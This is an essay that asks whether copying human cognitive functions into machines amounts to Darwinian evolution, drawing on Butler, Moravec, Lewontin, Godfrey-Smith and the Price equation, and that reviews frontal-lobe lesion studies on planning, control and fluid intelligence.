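# Would copying human cognitive functions into machines be an evolutionary process?

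## What is being copied, and what would make the process evolutionary?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as recognising a face, following a conversation or planning a journey. Psychologists call such abilities cognitive functions and identify each by what it does, regardless of the tissue or device that does it. Since the Second World War, engineers have reproduced one cognitive function after another in machines. Since long before the war, some writers have held that machines form a new branch of evolution, which begins with human designs and will eventually continue without them. Whether they are right depends on what engineers copy when they reproduce a function, and on what biologists require of a process before they call it evolution.

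In its strongest form, the claim is that engineers will keep copying cognitive functions until every important one has a counterpart in a machine. Machines could then do for themselves what people now do for them, including designing and building more machines. They would multiply, differ from one another and compete. Because they could also redesign themselves on purpose, while animals depend on lucky mutations, they would evolve much faster than animals ever did, with no limit on how far they could go.

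### The claim from Butler to Moravec

The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as the theory of natural selection. The English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of Darwin's *Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, as a naturalist traces animals back to a common ancestor. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also described the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as the useless remnant of a broad foot that once kept the hot bowl off the table, like a vestigial organ.

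Butler also wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. In his view, machines carry fewer useless remnants because people select more promptly than nature does. He expected machines to develop self-regulation that would serve them as intellect serves humans. He conceded, as the weak point of his case, that machines could not reproduce and so depended on people "for even the continuance of their species". He was describing controlled breeding, a form of evolution in which people decide which variants to copy. The strong claim needs uncontrolled selection, in which variants spread by their own success without anyone choosing them.

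Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms able to reproduce and to evolve into something other than their original form. They expected this evolution to be fast because it would work as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought all evolution did, with a giraffe that stretched its neck having longer-necked offspring. Culture already changes in this way because people pass on what they have learned, although biological bodies do not. Farmer and Belin expected the bodies of artificial organisms to do so too, since their "genome" would be a computer file that a designer can read and edit. In their example, a giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful and engineers its offspring to have them. Humans would do the editing at first, for commercial reasons, as they already do with the blueprints of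 cars, and more intelligent artificial organisms would do their own. New variants that a designer or a learner produces on purpose are called directed variation, and the whole case for great speed depends on them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, connected the claim most closely with cognitive functions. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* (excerpted on organism.earth), he predicted a time when "virtually no essential human function, physical or mental, will lack an artificial counterpart". Machines would then maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and human culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without human genes. Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) added a timetable. Robots would have the competence of reptiles after 2000, learn as mammals do after 2010, rehearse actions in an inner simulation after 2020, and reason like people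 between 2030 and 2040. The robots that reasoned like people would design their own successors.

Moravec was less consistent about whether the sequel would be evolution in Darwin's sense. In his essay *After Life* he wrote that culture would break free of its Darwinian roots once our descendants could design their own smarter progeny. In the 1994 paper he argued that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because designers see only a little way ahead, especially when the thing they are designing is more complex than they are. Some will make large mistakes and perish, and the lucky ones will found the next generation. The later argument is stronger, because foresight changes where new variants come from but, unless it is perfect, does not settle which of them last.

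*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) also estimates how much faster computer memory has grown than nervous systems did. It compares the memory of large computers since 1940 with the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, counting one bit as one neuron. The first electromechanical computers held a few hundred bits, about as many as early wormlike animals had neurons. Computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955, and the earliest fish, some 470 million years ago, had perhaps 100,000 neurons. Computers gained in a decade roughly what nervous systems had gained in a hundred million years, which makes the machines ten million times as fast. The calculation measures this growth but does not show what caused it. Computer memories grew because engineers designed bigger ones and customers bought them, and whether that amounts to evolution is the point in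 dispute. But in a piece for Edge, an online magazine, Moravec proposed that commercial viability would select the intermediate robot minds, as survival had selected every ancestor between the first vertebrates and us.

### Three ways of copying a function

These writers treat copying human abilities as a single operation, but engineers can do it in very different ways. A few terms help distinguish them. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine which output each input produces. Training automatically adjusts the weights over many examples or trials until the outputs are close to what the engineers want. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that works through a task in many steps, choosing each step as it goes.

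Most current AI copies functions by training. Engineers decide what a function should deliver, such as a winning move or a good translation, and adjust a model until it delivers that. They need not know how the brain does it, and the inside of the model may look nothing like a brain. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is similarly based on what nerve tissue achieves, not how its cells achieve it. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contains nerve cells that detect edges and movement, making about ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so a computer that executes somewhat more than a billion instructions a second can do the retina's job. Moravec scaled this up to a 1,500-gram brain, which he called a risky extrapolation, and got about 100 trillion instructions a second.

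Machines acquire the functions that engineers copy in this way separately, and often in an unexpected order. By 1994 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the hundred best chess players in the world, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces on a real board as well as an average person. Moravec argued that this was because animals had been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while humans had been reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand.

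Engineers can also imitate the brain's architecture, the way its parts are arranged. In the early years of cybernetics, the post-war study of control in animals and machines, researchers built electronic circuits modelled on nervous systems, and some of these learned to recognise simple shapes. Artificial neural networks, the design behind most present-day models, partly follow the same pattern. They have many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and they learn by changing those strengths. Such a network does nothing useful until somebody trains it, so engineers who imitate the brain's architecture usually also train the network for a function.

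Brain emulation, a far more ambitious approach, uses a computer model to reproduce a particular brain's activity from a detailed map of its cells and connections. The model copies every function of that brain at once, and its builders need not know which cells serve which function. In the Edge piece, Moravec thought that simulations of entire animal nervous systems, including hormones and changing connections, might become possible within decades, but he did not expect this approach to succeed first. He relied on a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, that it is usually easier to compose a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to work out how an existing circuit produces that behaviour. Moravec also foresaw ethical hurdles as the simulations approached human scale.

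The choice of route matters for evolution because it affects heredity, the tendency of offspring or copies to resemble their source more than they resemble the rest of the population. An emulation of one woman's brain would resemble her more than it resembled her neighbour. If the neighbour had an emulation too, the differences between the two women would reappear as differences between the two programs. A model that engineers train on the writing of millions of people has no single person as its source. It may plan or converse much as people in general do, but nobody could trace its planning to a particular person. Training can therefore reproduce a function of human brains in a machine without reproducing most of the variation among those brains.

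Once the model exists, its weights are a file, and computers copy files without error. A system can therefore inherit traits almost perfectly from an earlier machine, even though it inherits hardly any from particular people.

### What biologists mean by evolution

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "evolution". Farmer and Belin borrowed a broad sense of it from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who defined evolution as "a change from an incoherent homogeneity to a coherent heterogeneity". He meant the growth of anything from a uniform state into one with specialised parts that depend on one another. Stars, rock formations and societies all evolve in this sense. Machinery obviously has too, so if the claim that copying human cognitive functions into machines is evolutionary meant only this, it would need no argument.

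Darwin's sense is narrower, because it concerns populations and the reasons why they change. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles, and biologists and philosophers have quoted them ever since. A version that Lewontin wrote ten years later avoids a flaw in the original, and in slightly simplified form it gives these conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
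- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differences in fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Fitness here means the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves, not its strength or health. The 1970 version was flawed because it required fitness itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a counterexample. Suppose tall people have more children than short people in one generation, and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to the number of children. The population has still become taller, although nobody inherited an advantage in fitness.

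The conditions do not require genes, or even life. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will serve, including cultural transmission. In one of his examples, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues added a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Both forms doubled every minute without the chemical, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, the mutant would multiply about seventeenfold in a little over eight minutes, and the original fourfold.

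The RNA in that tube could not copy itself; an enzyme supplied by the experimenters copied it. Butler conceded that machines depend on people for their reproduction, but this is a weak objection to calling the process evolutionary, because selection needs copying to happen, whoever does it. Farmer and Belin similarly observe that many natural organisms cannot exist without other organisms.

The process can be evolutionary even if engineers design new variants on purpose. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he accepts that selection can act on directed variation. But he adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome. If engineers aim well enough that nearly every new version is better than the last, their design work explains most of the improvement. He also sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection. A dog breeder who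 picks the parents of the next litter is selecting, so controlled breeding meets his conditions.

The conditions do exclude change within one thing. A child who learns to read changes a good deal, but not through a process in which better readers leave more copies. An embryo develops without competing against other versions of itself. Similarly, a single model learns when engineers train it by adjusting its weights step by step. Selection occurs if they train a hundred models with different settings, keep the best few and derive the next hundred from those. Both procedures can produce the same improvement in the same product, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which one was used.

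Evolution by natural selection also requires reproduction, not just the removal of less successful variants. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A. The proportions change, but nobody reproduces, and he concludes that culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection. Similarly, a company that withdraws its weaker models is only culling until the remaining models give rise to copies or successors.

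There is a related gap in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve the design of AI systems, which then improve the next ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers the simplest case, in which each program designs one successor. The programs form a lineage, but each generation has only one member, so there are no alternatives to select from. Harris points out that fitness can then follow any course, including a decline to zero.

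### Replicators, and degrees of being Darwinian

Richard Dawkins and David Hull described evolution in terms of replicators, which are anything that can make copies of itself. DNA is the standard case, but the review *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024) notes that the concept is not limited to biology. Hull added the interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and whose success determines which replicators spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes debates about interactors from debates about replicators. In an animal, the genes are replicators and the body is the interactor. In AI, the file of weights might seem to be the replicator and the working agent the interactor.

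The analogy is useful, but it sets too strict a standard. A replicator has to pass on its structure faithfully, and Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution doesn't require this. Human children are not copies of either parent, yet human populations evolve. Given variation and differences in fitness, it is enough that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals chosen at random. By that standard, a model that engineers make by retraining and partly redesigning an older one can count as its offspring even if they changed every weight, as long as it is more like the old model than like rival models.

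Godfrey-Smith later dropped the single yes-or-no test. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of his 2009 book, quotes his definition of a Darwinian population as one that "has the capacity to undergo evolution by natural selection", and explains that he places such populations on a spectrum from paradigm to marginal cases. Another review, *Review of Peter Godfrey Smiths Darwinian* (2015), describes the spectrum as a space with several axes, one for each property that affects how well selection can work. Paradigm populations can evolve new and useful structures. Minimal ones meet the basic conditions and may do little more, and marginal ones have only some of the properties to some degree.

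Reproductive competition, where one member reproduces at another's expense, is one property that separates the grades. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that it is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. Lewontin did not require it. He counted two strains of bacteria as undergoing selection if one divided faster, even while both had more broth than they could use. The two positions are compatible if we take Lewontin to be describing the minimum. However, the strong claim about machines is about rapid and unlimited adaptation, which requires more than a population that meets only the minimum.

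Some philosophers would reject the extension to machines at an earlier step. Schoenmakers and colleagues report Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz's objection to research on the "evolution" of firms. Researchers group firms into populations by similarity, whereas reproduction and common descent link the members of a biological population. Firms of the same type lack these links, so on this view they are not the kind of thing that can evolve. The review adds that anyone who applies evolutionary explanations to a new field should show that both the facts to be explained and the way of explaining them are sufficiently similar to those in biology.

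The objection is strong against Butler, because he grouped clocks and watches by resemblance, and no clock ever produced a watch. It is weaker against AI, because a copy of a file of weights literally descends from the original, and engineers often know which earlier model they started from. The objection applies again when they train a new model from scratch and borrow only ideas from the old one.

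### The Price equation

Even when a population meets all three conditions, it need not change, and a formula from the population geneticist George Price shows why. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect or altered copying:

change in mean Z = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is an individual's trait value, such as its height. Relative fitness, w, is the individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The first term, the covariance of w and Z, is positive when individuals with higher trait values tend to leave more offspring, and zero when the trait and number of offspring are uncorrelated. ΔZ is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own. E_w(ΔZ) is the average of ΔZ across parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

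In a hypothetical population of 200, 100 individuals have trait value 0 and leave one offspring each, while the other 100 have trait value 1 and leave two each. The mean trait value is 0.5 and the mean fitness is 1.5, so the relative fitnesses are 2/3 and 4/3. The covariance between relative fitness and trait value is 1/6, or 0.167. If copying is exact, ΔZ is zero for every individual and the mean trait value rises to 0.667. A direct count gives the same result, since 200 of the 300 offspring have trait value 1.

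If copying instead fails in half of all offspring, and those offspring take their trait at random from an even mix of 0 and 1, the offspring of parents with value 0 average 0.25 and those of parents with value 1 average 0.75. The second group of parents has twice as many offspring, so the losses outweigh the gains and the copying term is −0.083. The mean rises only to 0.583. If every offspring takes its trait at random, the copying term cancels the selection term.

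| Population | Selection term | Copying term | Mean trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variants, exact copying | +0.167 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Two variants, half of offspring random | +0.167 | −0.083 | 0.583 |
| Two variants, all offspring random | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0.5 |
| All members identical, exact copying | 0 | 0 | unchanged |

Copying is necessary for evolution by natural selection but not sufficient. In the last row, every individual reproduces but nothing evolves. The same is true when a firm runs a million identical copies of one model.

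The equation also distinguishes engineering from selection. Suppose the owner of a thousand machines sends them all the same update, which raises the trait by 0.1 in each successor, and every machine leaves one successor. The mean rises by 0.1, but the selection term is zero and the whole increase is in the copying term. Directed variation appears in that term when it reaches every line of descent equally. In a real case both terms may contribute, and a graph of rising performance shows only their sum.

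Godfrey-Smith uses the same framework to construct cases in which selection and heredity are both present but produce no change in the average. In one, three short individuals (height 1) and two of the three tall ones (height 2) each have one offspring of their own height. The third tall individual has seven offspring, but only four are tall. Tall individuals are fitter on average, and tall parents have taller offspring on average than short parents do, yet the mean height stays at 1.5. The selection term (+0.25) and the copying term (−0.25) cancel because the individual that reproduces most also passes on its height least faithfully. The same thing would happen with a very popular AI model if the versions people derived from it kept losing whatever had made it popular.

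The three conditions don't account for how quickly individuals reproduce. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of cell that both split in two, so every individual has exactly two offspring. One type divides after a day and the other after two days. They are equally fit if we only count offspring, but the fast type multiplies by 2 every day and the slow type by about 1.41, so the fast type takes over. People can copy a machine in minutes or replace it after months, so the fitness of machines has to be measured as a rate of increase.

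Harris applies the equation to fitness itself and shows that, with exact copying, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the population of 200, the increase is 0.25 divided by 1.5, which takes mean fitness from 1.5 to 1.667. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can never fall under exact copying. This is a version of the theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The guarantee no longer holds once offspring can differ from their parents, and directed variation is meant to produce such differences.

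### Four steps

Running the same example for longer also shows that selection can continue for a long time without producing anything that was not there at the start. With exact copying, the mean rises from 0.667 to 0.8, then to 0.889, and approaches 1, where it stops because everybody has the trait and no variation remains. With half of the offspring random, the mean never exceeds about 0.64. Neither population will ever contain an individual with trait value 2 unless something supplies new variants.

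Between the human brain and the evolution that Butler, Farmer, Belin and Moravec had in mind there are thus four steps, and each calls for its own evidence:

1. From brain to machine. Engineers move a cognitive function from brains to machines. The evidence is a machine that performs the function.
2. From machine to machine. People or machines make new machines from existing ones, and the new ones resemble the particular machines they came from. The evidence is a lineage.
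3. Selection. The copies differ, and the differences affect how many further copies each leaves. The evidence is a selection term other than zero.
4. Accumulation. New variants keep arising, and later adaptations build on earlier ones. The evidence is a long series of such adaptations.

A process that includes selection counts as evolution by natural selection in Godfrey-Smith's sense, even without accumulation, which he deliberately leaves out of the definition. The strong claim requires accumulation, and it also requires the evolution to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new adaptations and never settles into a final state.

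Success at one step is poor evidence for success at the others, as the computer viruses of the 1980s illustrate. These programs copied themselves between disks and between machines without reproducing any human cognitive function of note. In the autumn of 1988, one spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and halted computing at many American universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin observed that viruses even had lineages, which people could arrange in a family tree by examining the code. But viruses did not accumulate adaptations by themselves. Random changes to their code almost always broke them, and human programmers made nearly every improvement in the family tree. Farmer and Belin thought that somebody would probably eventually create a virus with a robust ability to evolve far beyond its initial form.

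## What do the cortex and frontal lobes do, and can their functions be copied separately?

Engineers who copy cognitive functions one at a time assume that the functions can be separated. This is true of some functions, since a program can play chess without being able to recognise a chessboard. Planning, self-control and reasoning are harder cases, because they operate on what a person perceives, remembers and wants. Neurologists have studied this question for more than 150 years by recording which abilities people lose and which they keep when injury or disease destroys part of the brain.

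### The cortex and its frontal part

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, and most perception, language and reasoning depend on it. Anatomists divide each half into four lobes. The occipital lobe, at the back of the head, deals mainly with vision. The temporal lobe, beside the ear, deals with hearing and with recognising words and objects. The parietal lobe, above and behind the temporal lobe, deals with touch and the positions of things in space. The frontal lobes take up the rest, as much as half of the cortex according to the textbook chapter *The Frontal Lobes*.

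The rear part of the frontal lobes controls movement. People need the prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of it, to plan and to hold to a goal. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) describes this region as a set of interconnected areas that exchange signals with nearly all the brain's sensory and movement systems, and with structures involved in emotion, memory and reward. It receives sensory information only after other areas have processed the signals from the eyes, ears and skin.

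*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes three syndromes that typically follow damage to different parts of the prefrontal cortex. People with damage on the outer side of the frontal lobes have trouble forming hypotheses and switching from one rule to another. Damage on the inner faces, where the two halves of the brain meet, makes people apathetic, and in severe cases they barely move or speak. Damage to the underside, just above the eyes, makes people impulsive, irritable or tactless.

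*The Frontal Lobes* warns that the frontal lobes may have become known as the seat of intelligence by default, because researchers struggled to identify any clearer function for them.

### Patients who pass the tests

If a lesion (a patch of damaged tissue) impairs one ability and spares another, the spared ability may just be easier. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first ability but spares the second, and a lesion elsewhere does the reverse. *Brenda Milner*, an account of the neuropsychologist's work, gives an example showing that producing words and remembering them can fail independently. Patients with left frontal lobe damage could list few words when asked for as many as possible, but they recalled verbal material normally. Patients with left temporal lobe damage listed words normally but recalled verbal material poorly. Patients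 with right frontal damage did well on both tests but could invent few abstract doodles.

In the most striking frontal cases, patients lose the ability to run their lives but not their measured intelligence. E.V.R. was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both of his frontal lobes. Surgery to remove it damaged the underside and the lower inner faces of the lobes. According to Loring and Meador, he then put his savings into a business with a man his old firm had sacked, and lost everything. One employer after another dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also failed. He studied brands and prices at length before buying any small item, and he would not part with five broken television sets.

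Two years after the operation, E.V.R. had a verbal IQ of 120, a non-verbal IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, where the average on each scale is 100. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the standard test for frontal damage, in which people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Many frontal patients learn the first rule and cannot give it up, but E.V.R. completed all six stages in 70 cards. When examiners described other people's social and moral dilemmas, he gave sensible answers about what a person should do, but he did not act that way himself.

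Other patients show a similar gap. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases involving the frontal pole, the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tested three patients with IQs above 112 who did very badly when they had to divide their time among six small tasks or complete a list of errands in a real shopping area. An architect who scored average or better on a wide range of tests could no longer produce designs. Eighteen patients solved a standard planning puzzle normally but planned poorly when asked to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of time and money. A patient known as Z.P. often failed to respond to an occasional signal while busy with something else, although he could repeat the instruction accurately.

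All these failures occurred in tasks with little structure, where people had to decide for themselves what to do and when. In an ordinary test the examiner makes most of those decisions, which may compensate for the function the patient has lost.

There is less evidence for the gap between test results and daily life after frontal damage than its fame suggests. For *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) searched for everything written on the subject and found 28 relevant documents. Half of the academic texts were more than thirty years old, and recent articles kept citing the same few cases or one another. Accounts also differ on details such as the IQ of E.V.R., which Newstead and colleagues put at over 130.

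Some people lose much less than he did. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with right frontal damage who had no notable problems in tests, at work or in his family over nine years. Another patient, K.M., had epilepsy and frontal lobes damaged by a skull fracture. Eleven years after the fracture, surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes on both sides to treat the epilepsy, and he improved. His IQ rose from 83 to 94, his violent temper disappeared and he later served in the army. Loring and Meador explain that diseased tissue can disturb the healthy tissue around it, so removing the diseased tissue may do more good than harm.

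Two of the patients in the same chapter suffered frontal damage in infancy, one at three months and one at fifteen months. As adults they stole, lied, attacked people and neglected their own children. Unlike E.V.R., they could not say what a person ought to do in a social situation, presumably because they had never learned it. The prefrontal cortex thus seems necessary for acquiring some knowledge that other parts of the brain can retain afterward. Someone copying an adult function might be able to leave out parts of the brain that the function needed in order to develop.

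### How prefrontal activity could hold a goal

Miller and Cohen proposed a mechanism that would explain much of this. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means to reach it. The pattern sends extra activity to other parts of the brain, which helps some of the pathways already competing there prevail over others, but it does not do the task itself.

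Their main example is the Stroop task, which psychologists have used since 1935. A person sees the word GREEN printed in red ink and has to name the ink. Jonathan Cohen and two colleagues built a small neural network in 1990 that does the task in the following way:

1. One pathway leads from the letters to speech and another leads from the colour to speech. The word pathway has stronger connections because people read words far more often than they name colours.
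2. The word pathway supports the response "green" and the colour pathway supports the response "red". The two responses compete, and without any instruction "green" wins.
3. The instruction to name the ink activates a control unit, which stands for prefrontal cells. The unit stays active for as long as the task lasts.
4. The control unit gives extra input to the middle of the colour pathway. This pathway now outweighs the stronger one, and the network answers "red".

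Invented numbers can illustrate this competition. Suppose the word pathway gives "green" 3 units of support, the colour pathway gives "red" 2, and an active goal adds 2 more to the colour pathway. "Red" then wins by 4 to 3. If the person gets distracted and the goal's contribution fades to 0.5, "green" wins by 3 to 2.5, even though the person can still see and name colours as well as before. If long practice strengthens the colour pathway to 3.5, "red" wins without the goal's contribution. This fits the finding that prefrontal activity declines as people practise a task, and that frontal damage harms new learning more than well-practised skills.

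Reading loses out in the network because colour naming is strengthened, without any unit dedicated to suppressing reading. Miller and Cohen conclude that attention and inhibition are two effects of the same mechanism, holding a rule in working memory. Psychologists list these as separate cognitive functions, but if the theory is right, an engineer could not copy inhibition without also copying attention.

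The theory also accounts for some odd behaviour. One frontal patient who was making coffee performed each action correctly but in the wrong order, stirring the coffee before adding the cream. The French neurologist François Lhermitte took two patients with left frontal tumours to a room with a buffet and about twenty guests. According to Loring and Meador, the first, an engineer from a wealthy background, helped himself to food. The second, a woman who had worked as a domestic servant, unstacked chairs, arranged glasses and offered to serve. Neither had been given a task, and both believed that they were acting of their own accord. With no goal to favour a different action, the room seems to have triggered each patient's strongest habit.

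E.V.R.'s case fits the theory less easily, because he sorted cards without trouble and so could evidently hold a rule and change it. Miller and Cohen suggest that prefrontal regions may all work in the same way but handle different kinds of information. The underside deals more with social and emotional matters, in which the wrong response is often very strong. On this view, E.V.R. lost control over social and emotional matters but kept it over others. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any pattern of loss could then be explained by a difference in content.

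Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator. The trains do not run through the operator's cabin, and the operator is needed only when two of them must cross the same stretch of track. By this analogy, a program that perfectly reproduced the prefrontal cortex alone would have nothing to direct.

### Fluid intelligence and the multiple-demand network

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new and difficult problems when earlier learning is of little use. Psychologists measure it with abstract puzzles, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern. The British neuroscientist John Duncan attributes it to a set of patches in the frontal and parietal lobes of both halves of the brain, which he calls the multiple-demand network. Brain scans show that these patches become active during many kinds of demanding tasks. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule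 Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* gives working memory, holding back a response and switching attention as examples. In Duncan's account, the network breaks a complex task into stages and assembles what each stage needs.

Scans show which brain areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Lesions are better evidence of that. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with lasting damage to a limited part of the brain. They mapped the multiple-demand network from scans of 63 healthy people and the language network from scans of 220, and calculated how much of each network each patient had lost. They also estimated how far each patient's fluid intelligence had fallen by comparing their scores on two puzzle tests with the scores predicted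 from their age and their IQ before the damage.

Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network showed a greater fall in fluid intelligence (r = −0.304, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Damage to the language network showed no such relation (r = 0.043). After the researchers allowed for general ability, damage to the language network predicted low verbal fluency (r = −0.275), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not. This is a double dissociation between networks, but the effects are modest. A correlation of −0.304 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences among patients.

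Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested Duncan's account on a larger group and reached a different conclusion. They gave 12 items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.67 items on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.07, patients with left frontal damage 7.71 and patients with right frontal damage 6.49. The gap between the right frontal group and the healthy group was about 0.9 of the healthy group's standard deviation, which is a large effect. But scores did not differ significantly by whether a lesion touched the multiple-demand network or by how much the two overlapped.

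The two results conflict less than they seem to. Woolgar's team measured how much of the network a patient had lost, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues measured what percentage of the lesion lay inside the network. A tiny lesion wholly within the network scores 100 per cent on Cipolotti's measure even if it destroys very little. Only 23 of the patients with scans had lesions entirely outside the network, too few for a strong comparison. And when the researchers examined each part of the network separately, damage to a part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. Both studies therefore link fluid intelligence to frontal tissue, but they differ on whether the parietal part of the network is also necessary.

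Newer work from the same London hospital supports a role for the right frontal lobe in reasoning. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients and used new tests. In one, people had to find which of two sets of numbers followed the same abstract rule as a third set. Healthy people got 79 per cent right, patients with damage at the back of the brain 77 per cent, those with left frontal damage 73 per cent and those with right frontal damage 63 per cent. On the Stroop task and fluency tests, left frontal patients did worse than right frontal patients. Control therefore seems to have parts, which fits poorly with the idea of a single all-purpose network.

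The largest study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 23 tests taken by 473 patients and extracted the factor that all the tests share, known as general intelligence or *g*. Low *g* was associated with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with broken connections across the left half of the brain. An earlier study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), had instead tied *g* to frontal and parietal areas and the fibres between them.

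| Study | Patients | What it measured | Damage that went with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* | 241 | factor shared by many tests | frontal and parietal areas and the fibres joining them |
| Woolgar and colleagues | 80 | fall in scores on two puzzle tests | multiple-demand network |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | 227 | pattern completion | right frontal lobe |
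| Mole and colleagues | 247 | analogies and deductions | right frontal lobe |
| Sozer and colleagues | 473 | factor shared by 23 tests | left temporal and parietal areas and their connections |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Many of the 23 tests in the Iowa study require words, so damage to language areas in the left hemisphere lowers many scores at once and shows up in the shared factor. The London study used non-verbal patterns and excluded patients with language problems, so the "intelligence" it measured is a different mixture of functions from the one measured in Iowa.

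Sozer and colleagues also drew lesion maps for language, memory, processing speed and spatial ability, before and after removing *g* from the scores. The maps resembled one another significantly less after they removed it. So cognition has distinct parts, and also something general that affects performance on all of them and makes them harder to tell apart when researchers ignore it.

General ability does not explain everything that frontal patients lose, either. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, several patient groups' deficits in card sorting disappear once researchers allow for fluid intelligence, but their deficits in multitasking remain. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, describe the same split between classical tests and a more lifelike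 task. The evidence on fluency is disputed, but in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence and 1.30 below them on fluency, and the fluency gap remained after researchers allowed for fluid intelligence.

### Can reasoning do without language?

Many philosophers and psychologists have held that people think complex thoughts in language. If so, nobody could copy reasoning without also copying language. Evelina Fedorenko, who co-wrote the study of 80 patients, has argued instead that adults reason with a system separate from language.

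Scans of healthy people support a separation between the language network and the multiple-demand network. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and lists of nonsense words under six sets of instructions, from simply reading to answering questions about the meaning. In each person, the same brain areas responded more strongly to sentences than to nonsense words under all six. The multiple-demand network responded to both sentences and nonsense words, provided there was a task to do.

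*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* reports an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly disturb small areas of cortex in healthy people. Disturbing part of Broca's area, a frontal region important for grammar, made people worse at reasoning about sentence structure but not at logical deduction. Disturbing an area on the inner side of the frontal lobes seemed to do the reverse, but that effect was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only half of a double dissociation.

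Patients with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, provide the hardest test of whether thinking can be separated from language, and the evidence from them is mixed. Woolgar and colleagues cite reports of people with severe aphasia who can still think in complex ways, but they excluded patients with obvious aphasia from their own sample. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* looked for such people in a large dataset and found none. In card sorting, 70 per cent of the patients completed at least two of the six stages, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Patients who had lost mainly grammar but could still understand words often did well.

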